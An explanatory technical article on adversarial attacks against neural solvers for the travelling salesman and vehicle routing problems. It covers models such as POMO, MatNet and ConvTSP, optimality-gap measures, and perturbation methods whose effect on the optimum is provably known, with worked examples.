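# Adversarial attacks on neural solvers for the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems

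## Routing problems and the neural networks trained to solve them

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list exactly once. Vehicle routing problems add features of real deliveries, such as a depot, customers who want different amounts of goods, and vans with limited capacity. These problems are NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Operations researchers have spent decades writing programs that still find good routes, and over roughly the last ten years machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to find them much faster. An adversarial attack on such a network is a method for finding cases on which its routes are far worse than its test scores suggest. The attacker is usually a researcher looking for weaknesses rather than someone hostile.

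### What counts as a good route

An instance is one concrete problem, for example a particular set of 100 city coordinates. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, give the standard definition of the TSP. Given a cost c(i, j) for travelling from city i to city j, find the order π₁, …, πₙ of the n cities that minimises

c(π₁, π₂) + c(π₂, π₃) + … + c(πₙ₋₁, πₙ) + c(πₙ, π₁).

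In most of this literature, the cities are points on a plane and the cost of travel between two cities is the straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions. In the asymmetric version (ATSP), the cost can differ by direction, as it does with one-way streets. An ATSP instance is a table of costs without city coordinates, which affects how the networks are designed.

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), each customer has a demand and the vehicle has a capacity Q. A solution is a set of routes that all start and end at the depot. Every customer appears on exactly one route, and the demands along any route add up to at most Q. The aim is again to minimize the total travel cost.

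The usual score is the optimality gap:

gap = (cost of the solver's route − cost of the best route) / cost of the best route × 100%.

Five cities lie at the corners of a house-shaped pentagon. A and B are the bottom corners, 4 km apart. C is 3 km above B, D is 3 km above A, and E is the tip of the roof, 2.5 km from both C and D. The trip around the outside, A–B–C–E–D–A, is 4 + 3 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 15 km, and the other eleven possible round trips are all longer. If a solver instead returns A–B–D–E–C–A, which uses both 5 km diagonals of the wall, the trip is 4 + 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 19 km. That is 4/15 longer than the shortest trip, a gap of 26.7%. Anyone can check all twelve trips by hand, but 100 cities have more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible round trips.

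For the TSP, the best route usually comes from Concorde, an exact solver. *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) explains that Concorde repeatedly solves a relaxed version of the problem as a linear program, adds constraints that cut off impossible solutions, and splits the problem into branches to shrink the search. LKH3 is a heuristic solver that offers no proof of optimality, though its average gap on random 100-city instances rounds to 0.00%. For the CVRP, researchers mostly use LKH3 or hybrid genetic search (HGS), because no algorithm can solve thousands of 100-customer instances to proven optimality in an acceptable time.

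Two simple, fast rules serve as much weaker baselines. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion starts from a small loop and repeatedly adds the city farthest from it, at the position that lengthens the loop least. On random 100-city instances, *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) reports gaps of 24.73% for nearest neighbour and 7.59% for farthest insertion, which a network should generally beat to be worth training.

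### Building a route city by city

Most neural solvers are construction heuristics, meaning that they build a route from nothing. The Attention Model of Kool and colleagues set the pattern that many later ones follow. It works like this:

1. An encoder turns the two coordinates of each city into a vector of 128 numbers. Three attention layers then update every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so that each one carries information about where its city lies relative to the rest. The order in which the cities appear in the input makes no difference.
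2. A decoder combines the average of all city vectors with the vector of the current city and the vector of the first city. It can ignore the order of the cities in between, since all that remains is to find a path from the current city through the unvisited ones and back to the start.
3. The decoder computes a score for every city against this combination, sets the scores of visited cities to minus infinity (the "mask"), and converts the scores into probabilities.
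4. The route gains one city according to those probabilities, and the procedure returns to step 2 until no city is left.

The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For the CVRP, the network also takes customers' demands as input, and the mask must exclude customers whose demand exceeds the vehicle's remaining capacity.

Step 4 doesn't specify how to choose each city. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable city and produces one route. Sampling produces many routes by drawing cities at random according to their probabilities, then keeps the shortest. On 100 cities, Kool and colleagues got a gap of 4.53% with greedy decoding and 2.26% with 1,280 samples per instance, but sampling increased the running time for 10,000 instances from six seconds to an hour.

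An ATSP instance has no coordinates for step 1 to work on. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Matrix Encoding Networks for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, solved this with MatNet, which gives every city one vector as an origin and another as a destination. The origin vectors all start as zeros, and the destination vectors start as arbitrary distinct labels. Ordinary attention computes the weight between two vectors from the vectors alone. In MatNet, a small extra network mixes that weight with the corresponding entry of the cost table at every layer. On 100-city ATSP instances where a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, MatNet's gap was 3.24%, compared with 36.10% for nearest neighbour and 23.37% for furthest insertion.

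### Training without solved examples

Route length is easy to compute and optimal routes are expensive, which makes reinforcement learning attractive here. The standard method is REINFORCE. For an instance s the network, with parameters θ, samples a route π of cost c(π), and training follows the gradient

E[ (c(π) − b(s)) · ∇ log p(π | s; θ) ].

The baseline b(s) is an estimate of how long a route on this instance should be. It is needed because length alone reveals little about a route's quality. A 19 km route might be excellent for widely spread cities but is poor on the five-city house. If the baseline there is 16 km, the bracket equals +3 for the 19 km route, and a step of gradient descent makes that route's choices less likely. A sampled 15 km route gives −1, and its choices become more likely.

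Kool and colleagues took the baseline from a frozen copy of the best network so far, decoded greedily. At the end of each training epoch, they replaced the copy with the current network if the current one was better by a statistically significant margin. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler baseline that works better. A round trip has no natural first city, so the 15 km tour of the house is the same tour from any of its five corners. POMO therefore has the network build one route from each possible starting city and uses the average length of these routes, all on the same instance, as their shared baseline.

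The same idea helps at test time, when POMO produces one greedy route per starting city and keeps the shortest. Kwon and colleagues also added what they call instance augmentation. Flipping a map or turning it by 90 degrees changes the coordinates but not the shortest route. A square has eight such flips and turns, counting the original, so POMO solves eight versions of each instance and returns the shortest route it finds.

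Their results on 100-city instances show how much each change contributed. The Attention Model, retrained by Kwon and colleagues with the older baseline and decoded greedily, had a gap of 3.51%. POMO training cut that to 1.07% with the same network and a single greedy route. Using all 100 starting cities reduced the gap to 0.46%, and adding the eight copies reduced it to 0.14%. A solver that treated a map and its mirror image alike would gain nothing from the copies. They removed about 70% of the remaining gap, so the network's routes depend quite a lot on the map's orientation.

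MatNet uses POMO's training method but has no map to rotate, so it creates copies of a problem by reshuffling the arbitrary labels of the destination cities. Using 128 shuffles lowered its gap from 3.24% to 0.93%.

### Predicting every edge at once

Joshi and colleagues built a solver, known as ConvTSP, that has no step-by-step decoder. Its 30-layer graph network keeps a vector for every city and every edge (pair of cities), and outputs the probability that each edge belongs to the optimal tour. The full table of probabilities is called the "heat map".

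ConvTSP learns by imitation. Joshi and colleagues trained the network on one million random instances, with optimal tours computed by Concorde, to classify each edge as on or off the tour. Only 100 of the 4,950 edges in a 100-city instance are on the tour, so they gave that class more weight in the loss. In their comparison, imitation needed fewer training examples than reinforcement learning, but each example must first be solved. Concorde takes an average of about a quarter of a second per 100-city instance, so solving a million of them takes roughly 70 hours of computing.

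The network predicts each edge in the heat map independently, so the most probable edges may not form a valid tour. One city may have three connections and another only one. A search has to turn the probabilities into a tour, and the quality of the tour depends heavily on the search method. On 100 cities, following the most probable edge from city to city gave a gap of 8.38%, which is worse than farthest insertion. Beam search, which extends the 1,280 most probable partial tours in parallel and returns the most probable finished tour, gave 2.11%. Returning the shortest finished tour in the beam instead gave 1.39%.

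### Improving a route that already exists

Improvement heuristics start with a complete route, often a bad one, and change it repeatedly. In *Learning Improvement Heuristics for Solving Routing Problems*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2019) divide them into four parts: an operation that defines which changes are possible, a policy that picks one, a rule for accepting the result, and a condition for stopping. Typical operations swap two cities, move one city to another position, or perform a "2-opt" move, which removes two edges and reverses the stretch between them. On the 19 km trip A–B–D–E–C–A, a single 2-opt move removes the two diagonals, reverses D–E–C, and produces the optimal 15 km route.

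Traditional programs pick moves by hand-written rules, whereas learned versions use a neural network to pick them. The review *Learning for routing* (2025) describes the common design as an encoder that captures the instance, followed by an output module that gives probabilities for the edges to exchange. In *Learning 2-opt Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), da Costa, Rhuggenaath and colleagues trained such a policy for 2-opt moves with a policy-gradient method, a family that includes REINFORCE. They reported that the policy approaches near-optimal tours even from random starting routes.

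Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, write that improvement solvers generally find better solutions than construction solvers but take much longer. Kwon and colleagues' comparison for POMO, a construction solver, supports the claim about time more clearly than the claim about quality. On 10,000 TSP instances of 100 cities each, the improvement solver of Wu and colleagues had a gap of 1.42% after two hours, and that of da Costa and colleagues had a gap of 0.87% after 41 minutes. POMO reached 0.14% in one minute. On the CVRP, however, one improvement solver found shorter routes than LKH3 (an average of 15.57 against 15.68), using 4,000 hours of computing.

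### The scores on ordinary instances

Nearly all solvers that work from coordinates learn from generated instances, with cities placed uniformly at random in a unit square. For the CVRP, the generator also places a depot at random and gives each customer a whole-number demand from 1 to 9. With 100 customers, the vehicle capacity is 50, so a typical instance needs at least ten routes. Generating instances takes very little computation, and POMO's longest training runs lasted 2,000 epochs, each with 100,000 new instances. Test instances come from the same generator, and researchers call them clean.

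Kool and colleagues argue that complexity theory is about the worst case, and that someone who always faces the same type of instance only needs a solver for that type. By that standard, the networks have done well. The table gives average gaps on clean 100-city TSP instances. The 2026 figures from Askari and colleagues are for a single greedy route, with no extra starting cities and no rotated copies. Two of the solvers in the table are newer. LEHD builds routes city by city, but it learns by supervised training and has most of its layers in the decoder, so it reprocesses the remaining cities at every step. L2C-Insert can place the next city anywhere in the partial tour, while the others only append to the end.

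| Solver | Routes tried per instance | Average gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 24.73% | Kool and colleagues |
| Farthest insertion | 1 | 7.59% | Kool and colleagues |
| Attention Model | 1 | 4.35% | Askari and colleagues |
| POMO | 1 | 0.85% | Askari and colleagues |
| LEHD | 1 | 0.57% | Askari and colleagues |
| L2C-Insert | 1 | 0.46% | Askari and colleagues |
| POMO, all starting cities, eight copies | 800 | 0.144% | Zhou and colleagues |

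The test sets differ between papers, so small differences across sources mean little.

CVRP scores are somewhat worse, and harder to compare because papers measure them against different reference solvers. Kwon and colleagues reported a gap of 0.32% to LKH3 for POMO with 100 customers, while Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of 1.209% to HGS. Part of the difference arises because LKH3 was itself 0.538% behind HGS on Zhou and colleagues' test set.

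Averages this low mean that bad routes must be rare on maps that a uniform generator produces. A gap to the true optimum cannot be negative, so if the mean over the 1,000 TSP instances of Zhou and colleagues was 0.144%, at most 14 of them can have had a gap of 10% or more. The average does not show how the model performs on maps that such a generator would almost never produce. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same POMO model on deliberately perturbed instances, its average gap was 35.8%.

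## What counts as an adversarial instance of a routing problem

An attack needs a rule for which changes to an instance it may make, called the perturbation model, and a measure of how badly the solver does afterwards, called the loss. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, combined the two in a formal definition. Let s be a clean instance, G(s) the set of instances that the perturbation model lets an attacker reach from s, and f a solver whose weights stay fixed. The attacker searches for

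max ℓ( f(s′), π\*(s′) ) over all s′ in G(s),

where ℓ is the loss and π\*(s′) is the best route for the perturbed instance s′. With the optimality gap as the loss, the attacker is looking for the instance with the largest gap, and both costs in that gap are computed on s′. The best route for the original instance doesn't appear in the loss at all. The gap also deals with instances that have several best routes, since these all have the same length and the solver can return any of them without penalty.

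Zhou and colleagues define an adversarial instance less formally, as one that a perturbation model produces in the neighbourhood of a clean instance and on which the current model underperforms. Neither definition sets a minimum gap, so researchers usually report the average gap over a test set of perturbed instances.

No practical attack computes the maximum gap exactly. If an attacker finds an instance with a gap of 20%, the maximum gap is at least 20%. If the attacker finds nothing, the solver may be robust or the search may have been poor.

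### Why the comparison with images breaks down

The idea of an adversarial example comes mostly from image classification, where changing the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier stop labelling it "cat". This is an error only if the picture still shows a cat, so an attack budget limits how much the pixels may change. Geisler and colleagues point out that with a large enough budget, the true label changes or the picture becomes a meaningless grey square.

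In routing, a tiny change to the problem can change the right answer. If city E in the earlier five-city house moves from the tip of the roof to a point 10 metres above the centre of the wall, the best trip is still A–B–C–E–D–A. If E then moves down 20 metres, to just below the centre, the best trip becomes A–E–B–C–D–A, and a solver that still returns the first trip is wrong.

The old route is still only about 24 metres longer than the new best one, on a trip of 15 km. In general, when distances are measured in a straight line, moving one city by a distance d changes the length of any round trip by at most 2d, because only two legs touch that city. The old best route is therefore at most 4d longer than the new best route. If a solver's route is near-optimal before a small move of one city and far from optimal after it, the change in the best route can't explain the failure, because the solver's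 old route would still have been near-optimal.

There is also a limit to how erratically the best route behaves on typical maps. Chatterjee and Ray (2024), in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*, took n random cities and replaced each one in turn with a new random point, keeping the others fixed, which gives n new best tours. They proved that, with high probability, nearly all of these tours share most of their edges with one of a bounded number of tours, however large n becomes. The theorem covers random replacements on random maps, so it doesn't restrict an attacker who chooses both the map and the replacement.

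Routing also differs from images in that every perturbed instance is still a real problem. Any set of points in the plane is a TSP instance that someone could want solved, whereas most arrays of pixels are not photographs of anything. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the budget in routing measures how far the test data have shifted from the training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that a change be imperceptible.

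Budgets come in different units, so a gap measured under one budget is little help in estimating the gap under another. Geisler and colleagues added five cities to instances of 20, so a fifth of the resulting map was new. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, limited the number of edges whose cost the attacker could change. Zhou and colleagues set the size of the steps by which cities move.

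A perturbation can change the best route, so the attacker needs a way to find the new optimum. Solving every candidate again is slow for large instances. Geisler and colleagues call a perturbation model sound if it comes with a proof of what the new solution is, and they want that solution without running a solver again. They insert cities only where a condition determines the new best route. Lu and colleagues lower edge costs, which guarantees only that the best cost cannot rise.

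### Four borderline cases

Rotating a map by 90 degrees does not change the length of its optimal route, so if the network's route gets longer, the whole increase is the network's error. This is about the simplest sound perturbation, and it involves no distribution shift, since a uniform generator is equally likely to produce either map. POMO finds shorter routes by solving eight rotated and reflected copies of each map and keeping the best result, which shows that such errors are common, though small on average. Once POMO solves all eight, another quarter turn has no effect because it only reorders the copies.

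**An instance that is slow for an exact solver but easy for the network.** Suppose Concorde takes an hour and the network finds the best route in a second. The gap is zero, so the instance is not adversarial for the network. The reverse also happens. On 32 processor cores, Concorde needed 0.3 minutes for the 1,000 clean 100-city instances of Zhou and colleagues and 0.3 minutes for the 1,000 perturbed ones that gave POMO its gap of 35.8%. (On the CVRP, HGS took 14.6 minutes for the perturbed instances and 6.6 for the clean ones, so there the perturbation made more work for the classical solver too.)

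Slowness matters when a solver has a deadline. Lu and colleagues gave CBC, an open-source exact solver, half a second for each instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets to cover as much weight as possible. Their attack reduced the covered weight by 30%. CBC would have found the optimum without the time limit, so these instances are adversarial only for CBC with that limit.

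**An instance that is hard for every heuristic.** If the network, LKH3 and farthest insertion all return routes 10% above the optimum, the network's gap is 10% and the instance meets the formal definition. But it reveals little about the network in particular, and Geisler and colleagues wanted instances that are hard for a specific model. *DCL-GPGLS* (2026), which concerns training methods for vehicle routing heuristics, concludes from earlier work that "difficulty need not be a fixed property of an instance". Running other solvers on the same instances can show whether the difficulty is specific to the network. LKH3's average gap on Zhou and colleagues' perturbed TSP maps was 0.002%, so those maps are hard for POMO but not in general.

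It is also possible to build this check into the loss. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) describes a hardness measure by Zhang and colleagues that replaces the optimum with the cost achieved by a second, surrogate model:

hardness = (cost of the model's route − cost of the surrogate's route) / cost of the surrogate's route.

If both models produce solutions 10% above the optimum, the hardness is zero. The measure filters out instances that are hard for every solver, but it also misses any weakness the two models share.

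**An instance on which a fast insertion rule beats the network** is the strongest evidence against the network, and establishing it doesn't require the optimal route. The optimal route is at most as long as the rule's, so if the network's route is 20% longer than the rule's, it is at least 20% longer than the optimum. The margin matters because a simple rule will sometimes win by a fraction of a per cent through luck.

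The published evidence for such cases is indirect. Geisler and colleagues report that five added cities pushed ConvTSP's gap above 2%, and note that farthest insertion achieves 2.3%. But the 2.3% comes from clean instances, and farthest insertion might do better or worse on the attacked ones. By contrast, after the strongest attack of Lu and colleagues on 100-city ATSP instances, MatNet's tours averaged 1.69 million units, still well below the 1.92 million of farthest insertion on the same instances before any attack.

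### Cost, change in cost and gap

Ranking attacks by raw cost, change in cost or optimality gap can give a different strongest attack each time. This table illustrates how, using invented numbers.

| Attack | Solver's route before | Solver's route after | Best route after | Change in cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | +0.3 | 2.5% |
| Q | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 | +1.0 | 2.3% |
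| R | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 25% |

P has the longest solver route, but only because its original map had long distances. Q has the largest increase in route length, mostly because the attack moved the cities further apart, so even a perfect solver would have needed a longer route. R ranks first only when we measure the gap between the solver's route and the optimal one, because the optimal route became much shorter and the solver's route did not shorten to match.

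Something like R occurred in the experiments of Lu and colleagues. As a baseline, they halved the costs of randomly chosen edges in 20-city ATSP instances. This shortened the average nearest-neighbour tour by 1.1% and the average LKH3 tour by 2.7%. Nearest neighbour's gap to LKH3 therefore rose from 32.6% to 34.8%, although the attack would look like a failure if judged only by the length of nearest neighbour's tours.

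Lu and colleagues nevertheless define success by the change in the solver's cost. This is valid because they guarantee that the optimal cost cannot rise, so if the solver's cost rises, the gap between the two must have grown. Their definition misses cases like the one above, where the solver improves by less than it should, but it doesn't require computing an optimum, which matters for problems whose optimum nobody can compute.

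When a strong heuristic stands in for the optimum, the measured gap is too low on any instance the heuristic doesn't solve optimally. Geisler and colleagues found it hard to pass gradients through the step that turns ConvTSP's heat map into a route, so they maximised cross-entropy instead, which penalises edge probabilities that disagree with the best route, and computed the gap afterwards. A route can have many wrong edges and still be short. On the house with E near the centre, the old and new routes differ in three of their five edges and by 24 metres in length. An attack on cross-entropy may use its allowed changes to produce errors of this sort, in which case the reported gap understates the solver's worst case.

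Researchers need another measure for solvers with several objectives, because these solvers output a set of trade-offs instead of one route. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) ranks attacks by gap and by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible objective values the solver's solutions dominate. A low hypervolume counts as a strong attack. But like a high raw cost, it can also result from an instance that offers worse trade-offs, which is a good reason to report the gap too.

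### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and computes how the loss changes as each input, such as a city's position, changes. Geisler and colleagues use this method. It is efficient, but it requires a solver that is differentiable with respect to its input, which rules out most classical solvers.

A black-box attacker can only submit instances and see the routes the solver returns. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to choose which edges to modify, rewarding it for the increase in the length of the solver's route. This method uses only the solver's solutions, so they could apply it to nearest neighbour, LKH3, MatNet and commercial optimisation software.

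In a transfer attack, the attacker builds instances against one solver and tries them on another. Zhou and colleagues tested several retrained versions of POMO in both the transfer and white-box settings. For the transfer test, they ran each version on one fixed set of instances built against the original POMO. For the white-box test, they built new instances against each version. The two tests gave almost consistent results.

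A version of POMO trained further on adversarial TSP instances had a gap of 0.390% on the transferred 100-city instances but only 0.330% on those built against its own weights. On the CVRP the order was reversed, with gaps of 0.882% on the transferred instances and 0.935% on the white-box ones. An attacker with full access to a solver could always reuse the transferred instances, so the best possible white-box attack must be at least as strong as the transfer attack. On the TSP, the gradient method was evidently not finding the worst instances available. Low white-box gaps are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the term "white-box" suggests.

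### Related ideas that are easy to confuse with this one

Ordinary distribution shift means testing a solver on data from a different source, chosen without regard to the solver's mistakes, and averaging the results. Adversarial instances can produce much larger gaps. POMO's gap was 0.144% on uniform 100-city maps, 0.238% and 0.471% on two other artificial distributions that Zhou and colleagues tried, and 35.8% under attack. Lu and colleagues used a random baseline to isolate the effect of the search. On 100-city ATSP instances, halving the lengths of random edges made MatNet's average tour 0.3% shorter, while halving those of edges chosen by the trained attacker made it 2.0% longer.

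Robust optimisation deals with uncertainty about the instance. A dispatcher may have to fix a route at six in the morning without knowing the day's traffic, and want the route whose worst case is least bad:

min over routes π of ( max over possible travel times c of c(π) ).

A solver under attack has no such uncertainty. It receives the perturbed costs in full before it chooses, and the attacker looks for

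max over allowed costs c of ( c(f(c)) − min over routes π of c(π) ).

A perfect solver would always score zero on this second quantity, but could still give the dispatcher a route that performs badly in heavy traffic. Lu and colleagues also distinguish their work from robust optimisation, but they describe robust optimisation as optimising an expected score under a known distribution, which fits stochastic optimisation better.

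Average sensitivity is about how much the output changes, whatever its quality. Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, define it for an algorithm A on a graph G as

the average, over a randomly removed edge e, of d( A(G), A(G − e) ),

where d counts the elements on which the two outputs differ. Nobody needs to know the optimum to compute this. As Varma and Yoshida note, an algorithm that always returns the same output has the lowest possible sensitivity and is useless.

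A correct algorithm can also have high sensitivity. Varma and Yoshida consider a ring with an even number of nodes and ask for the shortest path between two opposite ones. The two paths around the ring are equally short. Whichever one the algorithm returns, removing a random edge breaks it half the time, and the algorithm must then switch to the other, which shares no edge with it. Its sensitivity therefore grows in proportion to the size of the ring, even though it always returns a shortest path and so has zero loss under the adversarial definition.

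*Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (2022) considers a worst-case version of sensitivity and a related bound on how much the output may change when edge weights change. Both concern stability, although the worst-case version more closely resembles an attack, and the algorithm designer has to control solution quality separately. Varma and Yoshida do not treat the TSP, and it is also absent from the list of later sensitivity results in *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025), which includes matching, minimum cut, knapsack and clustering.

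### Does anyone attack a routing solver?

It is harder to say who would attack a routing solver than who would attack a spam filter, because the attacker would have to want a delivery company's vans to take longer routes and be able to rearrange its customers to cause this. Zhou and colleagues concede that there may be no such person in practice, and neither they nor Geisler and colleagues report a real attack. Geisler and colleagues take misuse somewhat more seriously, but argue that remaining ignorant of a solver's weaknesses would be riskier than studying them. They add that white-box methods favour the defender, who has the solver's weights when an outsider probably does not.

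This research is therefore justified as a way to test solvers. Zhou and colleagues recommend adversarial testing as a sanity check before deployment, because it measures a solver's worst performance near the inputs a company expects. For example, a large retailer might add a few new customers to an existing route plan. If the new addresses form a pattern that the solver handles badly, the company pays for the detour and the customers wait, even though nobody intended harm. Geisler and colleagues point out that the real distribution of instances is usually unknown and varies by application, so a good average on uniform maps gives a company little assurance about its own instances.

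This is a good argument for running the test, but it doesn't show how often bad instances occur. Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how likely new customers are to appear in the wrong places, and the modest gaps on their two other distributions suggest that gaps near 35% are rare without a deliberate search. A company whose problem closely resembles the training data might reasonably accept the risk.

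Another option is to run a classical solver alongside the network and keep the shorter route. Zhou and colleagues reply that classical solvers can also be fragile, citing Lu and colleagues, and that a new kind of routing problem may not have a classical solver. The second reply is stronger. For the plain TSP, their own results support using a classical solver as a backup, since LKH3 solved the 1,000 perturbed 100-city maps almost perfectly in 2.1 minutes.

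## Perturbations whose effect on the optimum is known

Two attacks avoid re-solving every perturbed instance by allowing only changes whose effect on the best route follows from a short proof. Geisler and colleagues add cities to a map and know the exact new optimum. Lu and colleagues shorten the distances between chosen cities and know only that the best route has not become longer.

### Where a new city must go

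Suppose an attacker has a map with its best route and adds a city Z. Placing Z between two cities A and B means travelling from A to Z and from Z to B instead of straight from A to B. The extra distance is the insertion cost

Δ(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B),

where d is the distance between two cities. Let P and Q be neighbours on the old best route. The condition of Geisler and colleagues is that Δ(P, Q) is smaller than Δ(A, B) for every other pair of cities A and B. If this holds, the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

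The test has to cover all pairs of cities, including those far apart on the old route, because adding Z might make it worth rearranging the other cities. The proof rules out any gain from such a rearrangement. Let L and L′ be the lengths of the old and new best routes, and let R and S be Z's neighbours on the new one.

1. Take Z out of the new route and join R directly to S. This leaves a round trip through the original cities, which cannot be shorter than L. So L′ − Δ(R, S) ≥ L.
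2. Put Z between P and Q on the old route. This gives a round trip through all the cities, which cannot be shorter than L′. So L + Δ(P, Q) ≥ L′.
3. Together these give L + Δ(R, S) ≤ L′ ≤ L + Δ(P, Q), and therefore Δ(R, S) ≤ Δ(P, Q). But P and Q are the only pair with an insertion cost that low, so R and S must be P and Q. The two bounds are then equal, and L′ = L + Δ(P, Q).

The argument never uses the positions of the cities, so it works for any costs that are the same in both directions.

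### An example on four cities

Four cities lie at the corners of a unit square whose lower left corner is at (0, 0). The shortest route follows the perimeter and has length 4. The table gives the insertion costs for three positions of Z.

| Z goes between | Z at (0.5, 0.1) | Z at (0.5, 0.45) | Z at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two lower corners | 0.0198 | 0.3454 | 0.4142 |
| Two opposite corners | 0.1253 | 0.0018 | 0 |
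| The two left or two right corners | 0.5395 | 0.4160 | 0.4142 |
| The two upper corners | 1.0591 | 0.4866 | 0.4142 |

When Z is at (0.5, 0.1), inserting it between the lower corners adds 0.0198 to the route, while inserting it between any other pair would add at least 0.125. The condition holds, so the new best route has length 4.0198, and no solver is needed to find this length.

The condition fails at the centre. Z lies on both diagonals there, so inserting it between opposite corners adds no length, while inserting it into any side adds 0.4142. The optimum is still easy to find. A route that goes through Z between opposite corners must also travel along the other diagonal to visit the remaining two corners, which gives a length of 4.828. Inserting Z into any side gives 4.414, which is the shortest possible. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for knowing the new optimum.

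When the test fails, the proof still bounds the new optimum, because steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the condition. The new optimum is at least L plus the lowest insertion cost over all pairs, and at most L plus the lowest insertion cost over neighbours on the old route. For Z at the centre, this puts it between 4 and 4.414. If a solver returned a route of length 5, an attacker would know that its gap was at least 13% without knowing the exact optimum.

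Geisler and colleagues also give a weaker condition for maps. The best route on a plane never crosses itself, so it visits the outermost cities in their order around the outline of the map. A new city inside the outline therefore can't sit directly between two outermost cities that are not neighbours on the outline, and the test can skip all such pairs. On the square, this removes both diagonals. Z at (0.5, 0.45) then passes, because inserting it into the lower side adds 0.3454 to the route, compared with 0.4160 for the left or right side. Along the vertical line through the middle of the square, the original test accepts positions up to a height of about 0.19, while the weaker one accepts everything below 0.5. The centre still fails because all four sides tie, which is reasonable because there are four equally good routes and no single correct one to compare a prediction with.

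The attacker can add several cities by repeating the same test. After Z is added, the best route is again known, so the attacker can test the next city against it, counting Z among the existing cities. Adding five cities to a map of 20 means checking 190 pairs for the first city and 276 for the last, or 1,160 in all. Each check needs only three distances. The attacker must start from a true optimum, which a solver such as Concorde can compute once per clean map.

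### Searching for harmful positions

The test identifies positions for which the attacker knows the best route, and the gradient of the solver's loss indicates which of them are likely to worsen the solver's prediction. The white-box attack of Geisler and colleagues moves Z in the direction that increases the loss, so the prediction differs more and more from the best route.

A step in that direction can carry Z to a position where the test fails. A standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective as a weighted penalty and optimise both together (the Lagrangian method), but this would require more evaluations of the network. The constraint is also non-convex, and it is hard to replace with a simpler one. The attack instead forgets about the network for a moment and repairs the position by ordinary gradient descent on the violation:

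Z ← Z − η · ∇[ Δ(P, Q) − min Δ(A, B) ],

where the minimum is over all other pairs and η is the step size. The bracket is negative exactly when the test holds. If it is positive, the step moves Z to where inserting it between P and Q is cheaper relative to the closest competitor.

On the square, suppose the search has pushed Z up to (0.5, 0.3). Inserting Z into the lower side now adds 0.166 to the length, while inserting it into either diagonal adds only 0.029, so Z fails the original test. One repair step with η = 0.1 moves Z to about (0.53, 0.17) or its mirror image, depending on which diagonal the program uses. Inserting Z into the lower side then adds 0.055, and the smallest increase among the alternatives is 0.073, so Z passes again. The repair reverses most of the upward movement, so it can undo much of what the search has gained.

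### The attacks on DTSP and ConvTSP

Geisler and colleagues used this method on two networks for the TSP and, in the same paper, attacked NeuroSAT, a network for logical satisfiability problems.

DTSP is a decision solver. It answers yes or no to whether a map has a round trip no longer than a given length, and doesn't return a route. The attack added five cities to maps of 20 to 40 cities. A proven optimum is especially useful against a decision solver. On the square with Z at (0.5, 0.1), the right answer is "yes" for a limit of 4.03 and "no" for 4.01. A heuristic can prove the "yes" by finding a route of length 4.0198, but it can't prove the "no", because failing to find a shorter route doesn't show that none exists. Without the insertion condition, an attacker would have to run an exact solver on every map whose correct answer might be "no".

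The published accuracies for DTSP are in a plot without exact numbers. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the solvers they tested do not generalise well to small perturbations. For DTSP, this conclusion is about yes-or-no answers and is hard to convert into one about routes. If DTSP wrongly answers yes when asked whether a route of length 4.01 exists, it has underestimated the optimum by at least 0.2%, but the error does not make any route longer.

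ConvTSP's heat map does lead to a route, so the effect of the attack can be measured by the optimality gap, which rose above 2%. A 2% gap would add 300 metres to a 15 km trip, which most drivers would not notice. But it is close to the 2.3% gap that farthest insertion, a very simple program, leaves on clean maps, even though ConvTSP takes a lot of computation to train.

Farthest insertion would be easy to test on the attacked maps too, since it runs on a few hundred maps of 25 cities in almost no time. Comparing the attacked maps with maps that gained five cities at random positions would also help, because a network may do slightly worse on 25 cities than on 20 regardless of where the new ones are.

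The insertion attack's results are more damaging than the size of the gap suggests, because its instances are easy for anyone who has the old optimal route. Each new city goes in where it adds the least distance, and nothing else changes. ConvTSP isn't given the old route, so it can't use this shortcut. But it had learned to solve 20-city maps well, and adding the new cities correctly required only five small detours.

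### Lowering the cost of a connection

Lu and colleagues attack ATSP solvers because one entry in the cost matrix can change without affecting the others. They pick a connection from one city to another and halve its cost.

Halving the length of a connection shortens every round trip that uses it and leaves all others unchanged, so the optimal route cannot become longer. If the solver's own route becomes longer, that is therefore enough to show that the solver got worse. Its percentage gap also grows, because the excess over the optimum is larger and the optimum it is divided by is no larger.

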